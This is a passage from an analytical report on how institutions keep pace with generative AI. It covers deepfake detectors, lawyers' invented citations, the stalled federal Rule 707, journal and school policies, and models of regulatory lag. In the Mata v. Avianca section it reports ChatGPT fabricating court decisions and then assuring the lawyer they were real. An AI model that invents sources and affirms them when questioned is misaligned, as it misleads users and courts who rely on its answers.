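A small update restores much more performance in some detectors than in others. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, training on roughly 34 hours of recent audio raised the AUCs of three detectors from 0.43–0.58 to 0.88–0.92. Training on about 1,200 recent images raised one image detector's AUC from 0.53 to 0.73 but left the other two at 0.56. The researchers suspect they had too few images.

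Updating a detector can also make it worse at recognizing output from older generators, which matters because people can still use old ones such as Stable Diffusion. When Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues updated a small detector by training it only on the newest generators, its AUC on all the generators it had seen fell to 0.82, compared with 0.92 when they retrained it on all of them. The loss was smaller for a larger detector, which scored 0.96 instead of 0.99.

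Retraining on everything avoids most of this problem, but *EvoKnow* (2026) notes that it means storing a growing collection of old fakes. An alternative is to mix a shrinking sample of old images into each update. In tests by Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, this used 43% as much computing as full retraining and lowered AUC on the next generators by less than one percentage point.

### Can people hear the difference?

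People have not become much worse at recognising fake speech since 2021, but they now distrust more of the real speech they hear. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech generators, mixed with an equal number of genuine recordings. The game repeated the procedure of a 2021 study, which had 472 participants and 13 generators.

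| Correct answers | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People, fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| People, genuine speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Automatic detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The figure for fakes was stable overall but differed between generators. People recognised 75% of fakes from an older type of generator but only 61% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. The detector also did worse on some modern types, at about 84%. It was trained partly on the researchers' private data, which may have included output from some of the generators, so its score does not contradict the poor results on unfamiliar ones.

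The test itself may explain part of the fall in accuracy on genuine speech. At least some of the real recordings were new in 2026 and may have been harder to judge. Players also volunteered for a game about spotting fakes, which would make most people suspicious. Still, it is plausible that people are growing more distrustful, and that would do its own harm if they began to dismiss authentic recordings as fake.

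Listeners did far worse when they had to mark the synthetic parts of a recording. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 Americans heard 20 clips that were genuine, synthetic or a mixture of both. They marked only 8.3% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips as synthetic, compared with 3.6% in the genuine ones. Falsely labelling a clip as coming from a verified source had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

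By majority vote, the group classed all five fully synthetic clips as partly synthetic, so the listeners identified none of them correctly but had noticed something wrong. The study had few clips, and it counted any passage a listener left unmarked as one they believed was real. The two studies are therefore not directly comparable, but neither suggests that a bank or a court could rely on an ordinary listener.

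### When most files are genuine

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 files, of which 10 are synthetic, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. It will catch 9 of the 10 fakes, but it will also flag about 50 of the 990 genuine files. Only 9 of the 59 flagged files, or about 15%, are synthetic.

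In general, if a share *p* of the files is synthetic, the detector catches a share *h* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine ones, then the share of flagged files that are really synthetic is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If half of the 1,000 files were synthetic, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 25 genuine files, so 95% of its alarms would be right. Most tests use about equal numbers of real and fake files, which makes detectors look more useful than they would be at scanning a whole platform. With 10 fakes in 1,000, the newspaper would need a detector with a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be right.

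The detectors in the X test fell far short of that. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest false-alarm rate, 15%, and caught 55% of the fakes. Among the newspaper's files, it would catch five or six of the ten fakes and wrongly flag about 149 genuine files.

A false alarm does little harm if it only means that an editor looks at a picture again. The newspaper could clear more than 900 files and concentrate on the rest, while missing one fake. A false alarm is much more serious if it leads directly to punishment. If a university had run OpenAI's classifier on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, then at the published rates it would have flagged 26 of the AI-written essays and 81 essays by honest students.

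## How quickly have professions changed their rules?

The scientific journal *Nature* announced a rule on ChatGPT on 24 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. The journal would not accept a language model as an author, and it required researchers who used one to say so in the paper. Most journals now have a similar policy. Yet *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed any use of AI.

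A profession can therefore write a rule in weeks and still wait years for its members to follow it, partly because they have to learn that the rule exists and what it requires. The times below run from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 unless another start is given.

### Lawyers and invented citations

In March 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of them had used ChatGPT for research, and it had made up court decisions. When he asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such incidents, lists ten fabricated authorities in *Mata v. Avianca*. On 22 June the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because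 they had made misleading statements to the court.

The judge could act within four months because he did not need a new rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The FCC's ruling on cloned voices was quick for the same reason.

New rules followed anyway. In late May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release and within days of the first press reports about the Mata case, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers in his court to certify that a human had checked any text written by AI. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules are the basis for most states' rules of legal ethics, issued its Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024, 20 months after the release. As LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) explains, the opinion requires lawyers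 to have a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do, but not to become experts. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set clear policies for their firms. The opinion is advisory because the states, not the ABA, discipline lawyers.

Many firms still had no AI policy more than a year later. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes a survey of over 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025, in which nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work. According to the ABA Journal, 43% of those surveyed said their firm had no formal AI policy, and 54% said it offered no AI training.

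Training is spreading, at least among larger firms. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Ramps Up AI Training to Combat Breach Threats, Misuses* (2026) reports that, of the leading law firms that answered its survey questions on training, about 70% offer it for generative AI, and on average 73% of their attorneys have completed it. Law360 Canada's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that the share of law-firm attorneys with no AI training fell from 45% in 2025 to 34% in 2026.

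Invented citations have nevertheless become much more common. Charlotin's database had an estimated 712 decisions from around the world in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves, most of whom have probably never heard of Opinion 512. Another 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

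Cases involving lawyers' use of invented citations rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. Lawyers' use of AI more than doubled in the year before the autumn 2025 survey, so wider use probably explains only part of the increase. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations and may now catch some they would have missed in 2023.

In one sign of improvement, the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026). But such counts miss recent decisions that nobody has reported yet, so the fall may shrink as more cases come in. The United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026 alone, compared with 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

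The rule is simple, but following it takes work. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were citations to nonexistent cases. Most of the rest misdescribed or misquoted real cases, so a lawyer has to read each case as well as confirm that it exists. Switching to a specialised tool is not enough. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

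Some lawyers do not check their AI-assisted filings even after a warning. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

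Judges have made such mistakes too. In October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order had cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislative text. His law clerk had used a generative AI tool, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An Oklahoma judge admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing a ruling with two made-up citations.

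### The federal rule on AI evidence

American federal courts have no special rule for evidence produced by AI, and they will not have one before 2029. When an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge exclude unreliable conclusions. But it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies if a party presents a facial recognition match without an expert, through a technician who ran the program but does not know how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability test to the program's output.

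The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had been studying AI for about two years when it voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule on machine-generated evidence. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. An association of trial lawyers feared the rule would make it harder to use ordinary surveillance footage and location data, and others worried about the cost of hiring experts. The American Civil Liberties Union replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

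In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now and wrote a new version, which covers only AI, normally requires an expert to explain how the system works, and makes the party warn its opponent in advance. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting on 15 October struggled to say where AI ends and ordinary software begins. By early November officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

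If the committee proceeds, the rule still needs approval from the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and then goes to Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. That would be at least six and a half years after ChatGPT's release and about six years after the committee began its research.

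Rule 707 would apply only when everyone agrees that AI produced the evidence, so the committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for recordings that one side says are deepfakes. At present, a party that wants to use a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine. Under the draft, if the other side presented evidence of AI fabrication, the party would have to prove that the recording was more likely genuine than not. The committee has considered the draft at six meetings without publishing it for comment, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026).

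The committee has a reasonable case for waiting. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had reported a challenge over a deepfake, and the public comments exposed real faults in the first draft of Rule 707. But a new rule takes at least three years, so if the committee waits until deepfakes are common in court, judges will have to manage without a rule for years. Most of the judges surveyed favoured having one.

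Courts elsewhere have moved somewhat faster. A rules committee in Ontario, Canada, consulted lawyers on AI evidence in 2025 and had sent its proposals to the province's attorney general by November 2026, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). These proposals too would let a party challenge a recording as fabricated, but they still needed the attorney general's approval.

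### Scientific journals

Two days after *Nature* published its policy, the journal *Science* banned AI-generated text. It relaxed the ban that November to allow authors to use AI if they disclosed it. Ganjavi and colleagues (2024) reported in the *BMJ* that 87 of 100 highly ranked journals had guidance on generative AI by October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, but only 24 of the 100 largest publishers did. In a later study by He and Bu, 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies.

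Smaller organisations could save time by copying a policy. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 65 computer science conferences and found that 35 had rules on disclosing AI, 29 of which borrowed closely from the policies of four large societies. The societies wrote these policies in early 2023 and have since made only one to four minor changes to each. None of the four policies explains what details an author should disclose.

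He and Bu also found that the use of AI writing tools had grown just as much at journals with a policy as at those without one. They take this as a failure of the policies. But most of the policies allowed AI use as long as it was disclosed, so an author could use it heavily and still follow the rules. The low rate of disclosure is better evidence that authors are ignoring the policies.

Estimates from the wording of papers suggest that far more authors use AI than admit it. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Science Advances*, tracked words such as "delves" that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. Only 76 papers in He and Bu's sample, about 0.1%, disclosed AI use, so the gap is more than a hundredfold.

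Some of that gap is legitimate, because the two studies cover different papers and some publishers do not require authors to declare that they used AI only to polish their English. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) also reports that disclosure in He and Bu's data rose from about 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% later. Policies may have contributed, though the data cannot show that they did. Even at 0.43%, most authors who use AI probably do not disclose it. Editors can rarely prove that authors used AI, and honest authors may worry that disclosing it will make reviewers trust the paper less.

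### Schools

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in early January 2023, about five weeks after its release. Students could still use it on their phones, and the city lifted the ban in May. England's Department for Education published a statement on generative AI in March 2023. In the United States, where states and local districts run the schools, California was among the first states to issue guidance, in September 2023.

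The number of states with guidance passed 25 in the first half of 2025, roughly two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and had reached 35 by July 2026, according to Ryan. In most of these states, a district can ignore the guidance. Four states passed laws in 2026 that make it more binding:

| State | Signed | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 18 March 2026 | A statewide framework for AI, with which district policies must agree |
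| Virginia | 13 April 2026 | Data on students' use of AI, then guidance based on it for districts to follow |
| Oklahoma | 13 May 2026 | District policies in line with state guidance before the 2027–28 school year |
| Maryland | 26 May 2026 | District policies within 120 days of state guidance, which came out in June |

Other states, including Tennessee in 2024 and Ohio in 2025, had already required districts to write some kind of policy. Oklahoma and Virginia had published voluntary guidance in 2024. An Oklahoma district that waits for its deadline will adopt its policy more than four and a half years after ChatGPT's release, by which time a pupil who started secondary school when ChatGPT came out may have left.

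Teachers have learned about AI more slowly than officials have written about it. RAND surveys found that 23% of American school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023 and 48% by autumn 2024. In the second survey, 67% of low-poverty districts had done so, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts. These figures probably overstate how prepared teachers are, because a district can count a single session as training. In a June 2026 NPR/Ipsos poll cited by Ryan, more than half of teachers said either that their district had offered no guidance on AI or that they were not sure what the guidance was.

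It is much harder to say whether the guidance has changed what happens in class. Most of it is advice on topics such as privacy, cheating and whether to use AI detectors, which teachers can follow in many ways. Nobody seems to have measured whether classes in states with guidance use AI differently from those in states without it.

### Newsrooms

For newsrooms, response time could be measured from a slightly earlier date, because the technology website CNET was already publishing AI-written articles in November 2022. Readers found out in January 2023, and CNET had to correct 41 of 77 articles. The magazine *Wired* published rules for its own use of AI by early March, about three months after ChatGPT's release. The Associated Press followed in August with rules that let its journalists experiment with AI but not use it to write publishable copy, and required them to treat its output as unvetted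 source material.

Each of these organisations could decide for itself, but no professional body could impose a rule on them all. WAN-IFRA, a publishers' association, surveyed newsrooms in spring 2023 and found that about half used tools such as ChatGPT and 20% had guidelines from management. The Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed over 200 journalists, mostly in poorer countries, and reported in January 2025 that 82% used AI and 13% had an official policy at work. Both samples are small and they differ too much to show a trend, but neither is evidence that most newsrooms had rules.

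The best measure of practice comes from Russell and colleagues' *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). They ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles published by 1,500 newspapers in the summer of 2025, and it flagged about 9% as wholly or partly AI-written. They then read 100 of the flagged articles and found that five disclosed the use of AI. This shows that readers were rarely told, but it doesn't exactly measure how often journalists broke a rule, because a few of the other articles may have been false alarms and some newspapers may not have required disclosure.

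An editor's rule may also miss work from outside the newsroom. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to make it for a syndication company, and the newspaper's journalists had not worked on it.

### Did authority and cost make the difference?

| Profession | Time to first rule or guidance | Time to majority coverage | Evidence of changed practice |
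|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 6 months (a Texas judge's order); 20 months (ABA opinion) | Unclear; 43% reported no firm policy after about 34 months | More training, but 361 American lawyers' cases by October 2026, up from 207 in all of 2025 |
| Federal courts, on AI evidence | No rule yet; at least 78 months | – | – |
| Scientific journals | 2 months | Under 11 months for leading journals; at most 3 years for a broad sample | About 0.1% of papers disclose AI use |
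| Schools | 5 weeks (New York City's ban); 10 months (California's guidance) | About 2.5 years for American states | Not measured; over half of teachers have no guidance or are unsure what it is |
| Newsrooms | 3 months | Not shown | 5 of 100 flagged articles disclosed AI use |

One plausible explanation for these results is that professions adopt rules quickly when a single body can issue them, but individuals change their practice slowly when they lose little by ignoring the rules.

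Institutions that can set rules without anyone else's agreement have sometimes acted quickly. *Nature*, Judge Starr and New York City's schools all did so within six months. But the ABA's ethics committee could also issue its opinion alone, and it took 20 months. Each state's education department can publish guidance for its own districts, yet 15 states had none by July 2026. Sole authority makes a fast rule possible, but someone still has to treat the matter as urgent. The number of approvals a rule needs seems to matter more than who writes it. One committee drafts the evidence rule, but it was the slowest because several other bodies have to approve the draft.

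Responding quickly also had drawbacks. New York City dropped its ban after about four months, and *Science* dropped its own after ten. Both had banned a new tool before they knew how people would use it.

The second half fits scientists and newspapers well, since an author or newspaper that hides the use of AI saves some trouble and is unlikely to get caught. It also fits judges, since federal judges have their jobs for life and the lawyers in a case cannot fine them.

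Lawyers are the clearest exception. They risk public humiliation, fines and even suspension, and the other side has good reason to check their citations, but the number of cases has risen steeply. The typical penalty is smaller than in the famous cases. Of the 587 cases involving American lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Courts are also more lenient with lawyers who admit the error immediately, according to a study of 100 cases described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026). The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the 361 cases in 2026 amount to roughly one for every 3,600 lawyers, a risk small enough that a lawyer with a deadline that evening may well ignore it.

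The count of cases is also a poor measure of how lawyers in general behave, because it includes lawyers caught filing invented citations but not those who read about *Mata v. Avianca* and have checked everything since. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalls expecting in 2023 that publicity would warn most professionals off, and calls that expectation naive. It may have been correct for most of them, since a small careless minority could account for every case in the database.

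Schools do not fit the explanation either. The main problem there seems to be that some teachers do not know their district's guidance, and stricter penalties would do little to fix that.

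## How can the two speeds be compared?

The simplest comparison divides an institution's response time by the time between capability generations. If a legislature needs three years to respond and a new generation arrives every year, the legislature is always about three generations behind. A second method uses the doubling time of a measured capability to calculate how much it grows while the institution responds. Both calculations are simple arithmetic, not taken from a published study, and are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. A third method, a mathematical model from January 2026, is meant to add up the consequences of the delay over time.

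### Generations awaiting a response

If the response time is *L* and the time between generations is *T*, an average of *L*/*T* generations are awaiting a response at any moment. This follows from Little's law, a theorem about queues that John Little proved in 1961. As Little and Graves (2008) explain in *Little's Law*, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If five women a day enter a maternity ward and stay an average of 2.5 days, the ward has an average of 12.5 mothers in it.

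To see why, suppose a nurse counts the mothers every day for a year and adds up the counts. Each mother appears in the total once for every day she stayed, so the total equals the number of mothers times their average stay. Dividing by the number of days gives the average count on one side, and arrivals per day times the average stay on the other. (Mothers who are there on the first or last day cause a small error, which shrinks as the period gets longer.)

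If a new generation of AI arrives every *T* years and institutions take *L* years to respond to each one, the number of generations awaiting a response is *L*/*T*. For example, if institutions take three years to respond and a new generation arrives every year, three generations are awaiting a response.

The generations don't have to arrive at regular intervals. *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory*, a textbook chapter, notes that the formula still works with a varying arrival rate if *T* reflects the long-run average. This is useful for deepfakes, where the steps came four to 13 months apart. But if the intervals keep shrinking, there is no stable average, and *L*/*T* only roughly describes one moment.

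### When the backlog grows

The figure of three assumes that the institution can work on several generations at once. Suppose instead that a single committee deals with them one at a time and spends three years on each. After 12 years, 12 generations have arrived and the committee has dealt with four. The tenth generation arrives nine years after the first, and the committee completes its response 21 years after that.

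The backlog grows without limit whenever *L* exceeds *T*. Wu (2026) states in *Queuing models* that a queue with unlimited room is stable only if items arrive more slowly than the servers can collectively process them. If *L* is three years and *T* is one, three committees could just keep up with generations that arrived exactly once a year, but irregular timing would require four.

Irregular timing causes long delays even for a committee that seems fast enough. Suppose a generation arrives every ten months on average and the committee takes an average of nine months to respond to each. If the gaps and the response times both vary randomly, as the standard queue model assumes, Wu's formulas give an average of 90 months between a generation's arrival and the end of the response. If every response takes exactly nine months, the average is still about 50 months. The committee falls behind when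 several generations arrive close together, and it cannot work ahead during a quiet year because the next generations do not exist yet. These are long-run averages, and a committee facing its first few generations would not have such long delays.

Few real institutions have a queue like this, because one response can deal with several generations. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, also covers forgeries made with tools that appeared while Congress was working on it. Makers of detection tools fit the queue model better, since each generator that works in a new way may need its own update. But they can also skip older generators and retrain on the newest. This resembles a queue of limited size, which turns items away when it is full, so the backlog can't grow forever but some items never get served.

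*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the mismatch as an inequality in which the time between consequential changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess and respond to them. The paper adds that the inequality does not show that safeguards fail or that the gap widens, because existing restrictions may cover a change and developers can postpone deployment.

If *L* and *T* stay constant and the institution can work on several generations at once, it stays the same number of generations behind. Marchant's claim that the gap is growing therefore requires longer response times, shorter generations or a backlog from handling generations one at a time. The recent fall in METR's doubling times is some evidence for shorter generations, at least in software.

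### How much capability grows during the response

Now let *T* be the doubling time. A capability that starts at 1 reaches 2 after one doubling and 4 after two, so during a response of length *L* it grows by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup>.

If capability doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times during a 24-month response and grows about 11-fold. If it doubles every four months, it doubles six times and grows 64-fold. The institution takes two years in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the doubling time, *T*, and researchers disagree about its value. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its measure, puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, while AISI's May estimate is close to four.

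The table applies both calculations to some response times for synthetic media. It uses a rate of one step in abuse every eight months, roughly the average between 2022 and 2025.

| Response | Response time | Steps awaiting a response | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ruling on cloned voices | 18 days | 0.07 | 1.06 times | 1.1 times |
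| EU code on marking AI content | 7 months | 0.9 | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | 11 months | 1.4 | 3 times | 7 times |
| India's rules on synthetic media | 24 months | 3 | 11 times | 64 times |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, from Stable Diffusion to signature | 33 months | 4.1 | 26 times | 304 times |

The starting events differ again, but the table shows how differently the two calculations treat a long response. Lengthening a response from 11 months to 33 triples the number of steps awaiting a response, but at a four-month doubling time it multiplies the growth in capability by 45. At the same doubling time, responding a year sooner cuts that growth to an eighth, whether the response would have taken two years or five.

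The larger numbers are extrapolations. If the best model's time horizon grew 11-fold from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, it would reach about 57 hours. If it grew 64-fold, it would reach about 341 hours, or two months of full-time work. METR cannot measure either, because none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, and it reported in March 2026 that the error is often a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026).

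Testing models on longer tasks might not solve the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that so far a task's difficulty has risen fairly steadily with the time people need for it, but there is no prior reason to expect much longer tasks to follow the same trend. The measured horizon would suddenly jump if week-long tasks turned out to be only slightly harder for a model than day-long ones, and it would stall if they were much harder.

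The formula also treats the doubling time as fixed. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay constant, steady exponential growth occurs only at the exact boundary between growth that dies out and growth that accelerates by itself. Companies have kept adding both, which makes steady growth less surprising but does not guarantee it. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four halfway through a 24-month response, capability would grow about 26-fold.

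### Why a longer time horizon is not proportionally more harm

The "64 times" figure does not mean 64 times as much harm, partly because of what the time horizon measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple mechanism behind the horizon. If a task consists of *n* steps that must all succeed, and a model fails at each step with probability *ε*, it completes the task with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The longest task it completes half the time therefore has about 0.69/*ε* steps, so doubling the horizon means halving the error rate per step.

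Take a model that fails at 1% of steps and a later one with a horizon 64 times as long, which fails at about 0.016%. The effect on misuse depends on how many steps the misuse takes:

| Length of task | Earlier model succeeds | Later model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 99.8% |
| 69 steps | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 86% |

The improvement hardly matters for a ten-step task, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, because the earlier model was already good enough. But on a 1,000-step task, such as a long attack on a company's network, the later model is about 20,000 times as likely to succeed. So harm can grow much less or much more than the time horizon does. The exact percentages are unreliable, because the steps in real tasks are not independent and models can notice and repair their own mistakes.

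Fogelson and colleagues draw a related distinction between kinds of harm. Sometimes most of the damage becomes possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to reliably automate a phishing campaign or help someone reproduce a known software flaw, and further improvement adds little. Other quantities, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach or how fast the attacker can adapt to active defenders, have no obvious ceiling. An institution worried about the first kind of harm mainly needs to know when models will cross the threshold, which it cannot learn from a growth factor.

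METR's January note, by one of the researchers who developed the measure, gives further reasons for caution. Doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Horizons also differ between domains. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen than for software and research tasks.

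METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the growth factor of 304 in the last row of the earlier table has little bearing on deepfakes. It is more relevant to a law on cyberattacks, although the harm from those also depends on how many people attack and how well others defend themselves.

### Kim's model of the delay

Both calculations compare two points in time and ignore partial progress in between. In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), independent researcher Taeyoon Kim tries to include that progress with the Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model. The model represents the spread of generative AI and the growth of regulation as two S-shaped curves. Each starts slowly, rises steeply in the middle and levels off at 1, which stands for complete diffusion or complete regulatory coverage. Kim calls the area between the curves, wherever technology is ahead,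 the "total social burden".

With *t* in years since the release of ChatGPT, the technology curve is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.386(*t* − 1)</sup>).

The number 1.386 sets how steep the curve is. Kim derives it from a 2022 estimate that the computing power used for training doubles every six months. The curve reaches its midpoint, 0.5, after one year.

The institutional curve depends on two quantities. The start lag is the time until institutions cover 10% of what they eventually will, and Kim sets it at 1.67 years, the time from ChatGPT's release to the EU AI Act's entry into force. The rollout is the time from 10% coverage to 90%, which Kim sets at two years because most of the Act was due to apply 24 months after it entered into force. The midpoint lies halfway through the rollout, at 1.67 + 1 = 2.67 years:

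*I*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2.197(*t* − 2.67)</sup>).

Kim then adds up the gap between the curves over 15 years. Starting a year earlier cuts this total by 64.2%, while halving the rollout to one year cuts it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that an early start is roughly twice as effective as fast enforcement, and recommends that governments establish preliminary rules or guidelines rather than wait for a flawless law.

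The paper includes its code, and recalculating the results gives the same percentages. The baseline burden is 1.51 years. When two such curves rise from 0 to 1, the area between them equals the horizontal distance between their midpoints, which is 1.67 years here. Kim's figure is slightly smaller because the count begins at ChatGPT's release, when the technology curve is already at 0.2, and omits the earlier gap.

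### Does an early start really help twice as much?

The two-to-one advantage follows from how Kim defines the curves. The midpoint is the start lag plus half the rollout, so cutting a year from the start lag moves it a year earlier, while cutting a year from the rollout moves it six months earlier. Since the burden is roughly the distance between the midpoints, cutting the start lag was bound to reduce it about twice as much. Kim derives this ratio from the formula before running the simulation, then says the simulation confirms it, though the simulation could hardly have given a different answer.

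Starting earlier has only a slight advantage over a faster rollout if both move the midpoint by the same amount. Starting six months earlier cuts the burden by 32.8%, compared with 30.3% for halving the rollout time.

The idea behind the definition is sensible. In Kim's two scenarios, institutions reach 90% coverage on the same date, 2.67 years after ChatGPT's release, but the early starters have some rules in place sooner, and people benefit from those rules in the meantime. However, the model does not include costs, so a government could not use it to tell whether starting a year earlier is easier or harder than halving the rollout time, which it would need to know before choosing.

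The technology curve causes a bigger problem because it levels off. It starts at 0.2 and can never pass 1, so the technology can grow at most fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, in 15 years. Kim sets the slope using a six-month doubling time, which would produce 30 doublings over the same period. In the model, the technology reaches 90% of its final level by about July 2025. A ceiling makes sense for diffusion, since the share of people using a chatbot can't exceed 100%. It makes little sense for capability or computing power, yet Kim bases the slope of a diffusion curve on the growth of computing power. Kim acknowledges that capability normally takes time to affect society, but assumes no such delay in order to simulate the maximum pressure.

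Kim also does not explain why the technology curve reaches its midpoint one year after ChatGPT's release. A midpoint of two years is at least as plausible if the curve describes how AI spreads through the economy, and it reduces the baseline burden from 1.51 to 0.65 without any government action.

In the model, institutions always catch up. The baseline curve reaches 99% coverage in about September 2027, and the burden stays practically zero after that. The model leaves out new AI models that create harms the rules missed, courts that strike down laws and detectors that stop working. It therefore describes one wave of technology and one response, but the pace mismatch is a problem mostly because there may be many waves.

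On the day of ChatGPT's release, institutions in the model cover only 0.3% of what they eventually will. In reality, general laws, such as those against fraud and stalking, already applied to people who used AI. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots, states that a governance lag "does not imply a regulatory vacuum". A higher starting level in the model would lower the burden and reduce the potential gain from an early start.

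Kim describes the timing lever as starting legislative discussions earlier, but the calibration measures the start lag from ChatGPT's release, when the Commission's proposal was already 19 months old. The 1.67-year lag therefore covers only the last part of the 39 months between the proposal and the Act's entry into force. For the lag to be a year shorter, the Act would have had to enter into force in August 2023. The EU could have achieved that by proposing the Act in 2020 or by negotiating faster, but most people would call faster negotiation a matter of efficiency rather than timing. An Act finished that early might also have lacked rules for general-purpose models, but Kim's calculation would treat its coverage as equally good.

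The 24-month rollout figure is also now too low for part of the Act. The EU has postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force. Using 40 months raises the burden by about 45%, to 2.2 years.

Kim's recommendation of early guidelines is useful only if guidelines have an effect. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and early consultations alone do not end the lag. By that standard, guidance that companies are free to ignore would not shift the institutional curve.

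Kim acknowledges much of this, noting that the paper relies on theoretical assumptions rather than extensive historical data and that its percentages illustrate a structure and are not predictions. The picture of harm as an area is still useful. It shows that an incomplete response can be worthwhile before a complete one arrives, and that the burden depends on the distance between the curves, which can shrink if either one moves.

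### What if the technology arrived a year later?

Kim moves only the institutional curve, but the same code can also move the technology curve. If developers released everything a year later and institutions kept their original timetable, the technology curve would reach its midpoint after two years instead of one. The distance between the midpoints would fall from 1.67 years to 0.67, and the burden would fall from about 1.51 to 0.65, or by 57%.

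| Scenario | Technology midpoint (years) | Institutional midpoint (years) | Burden (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
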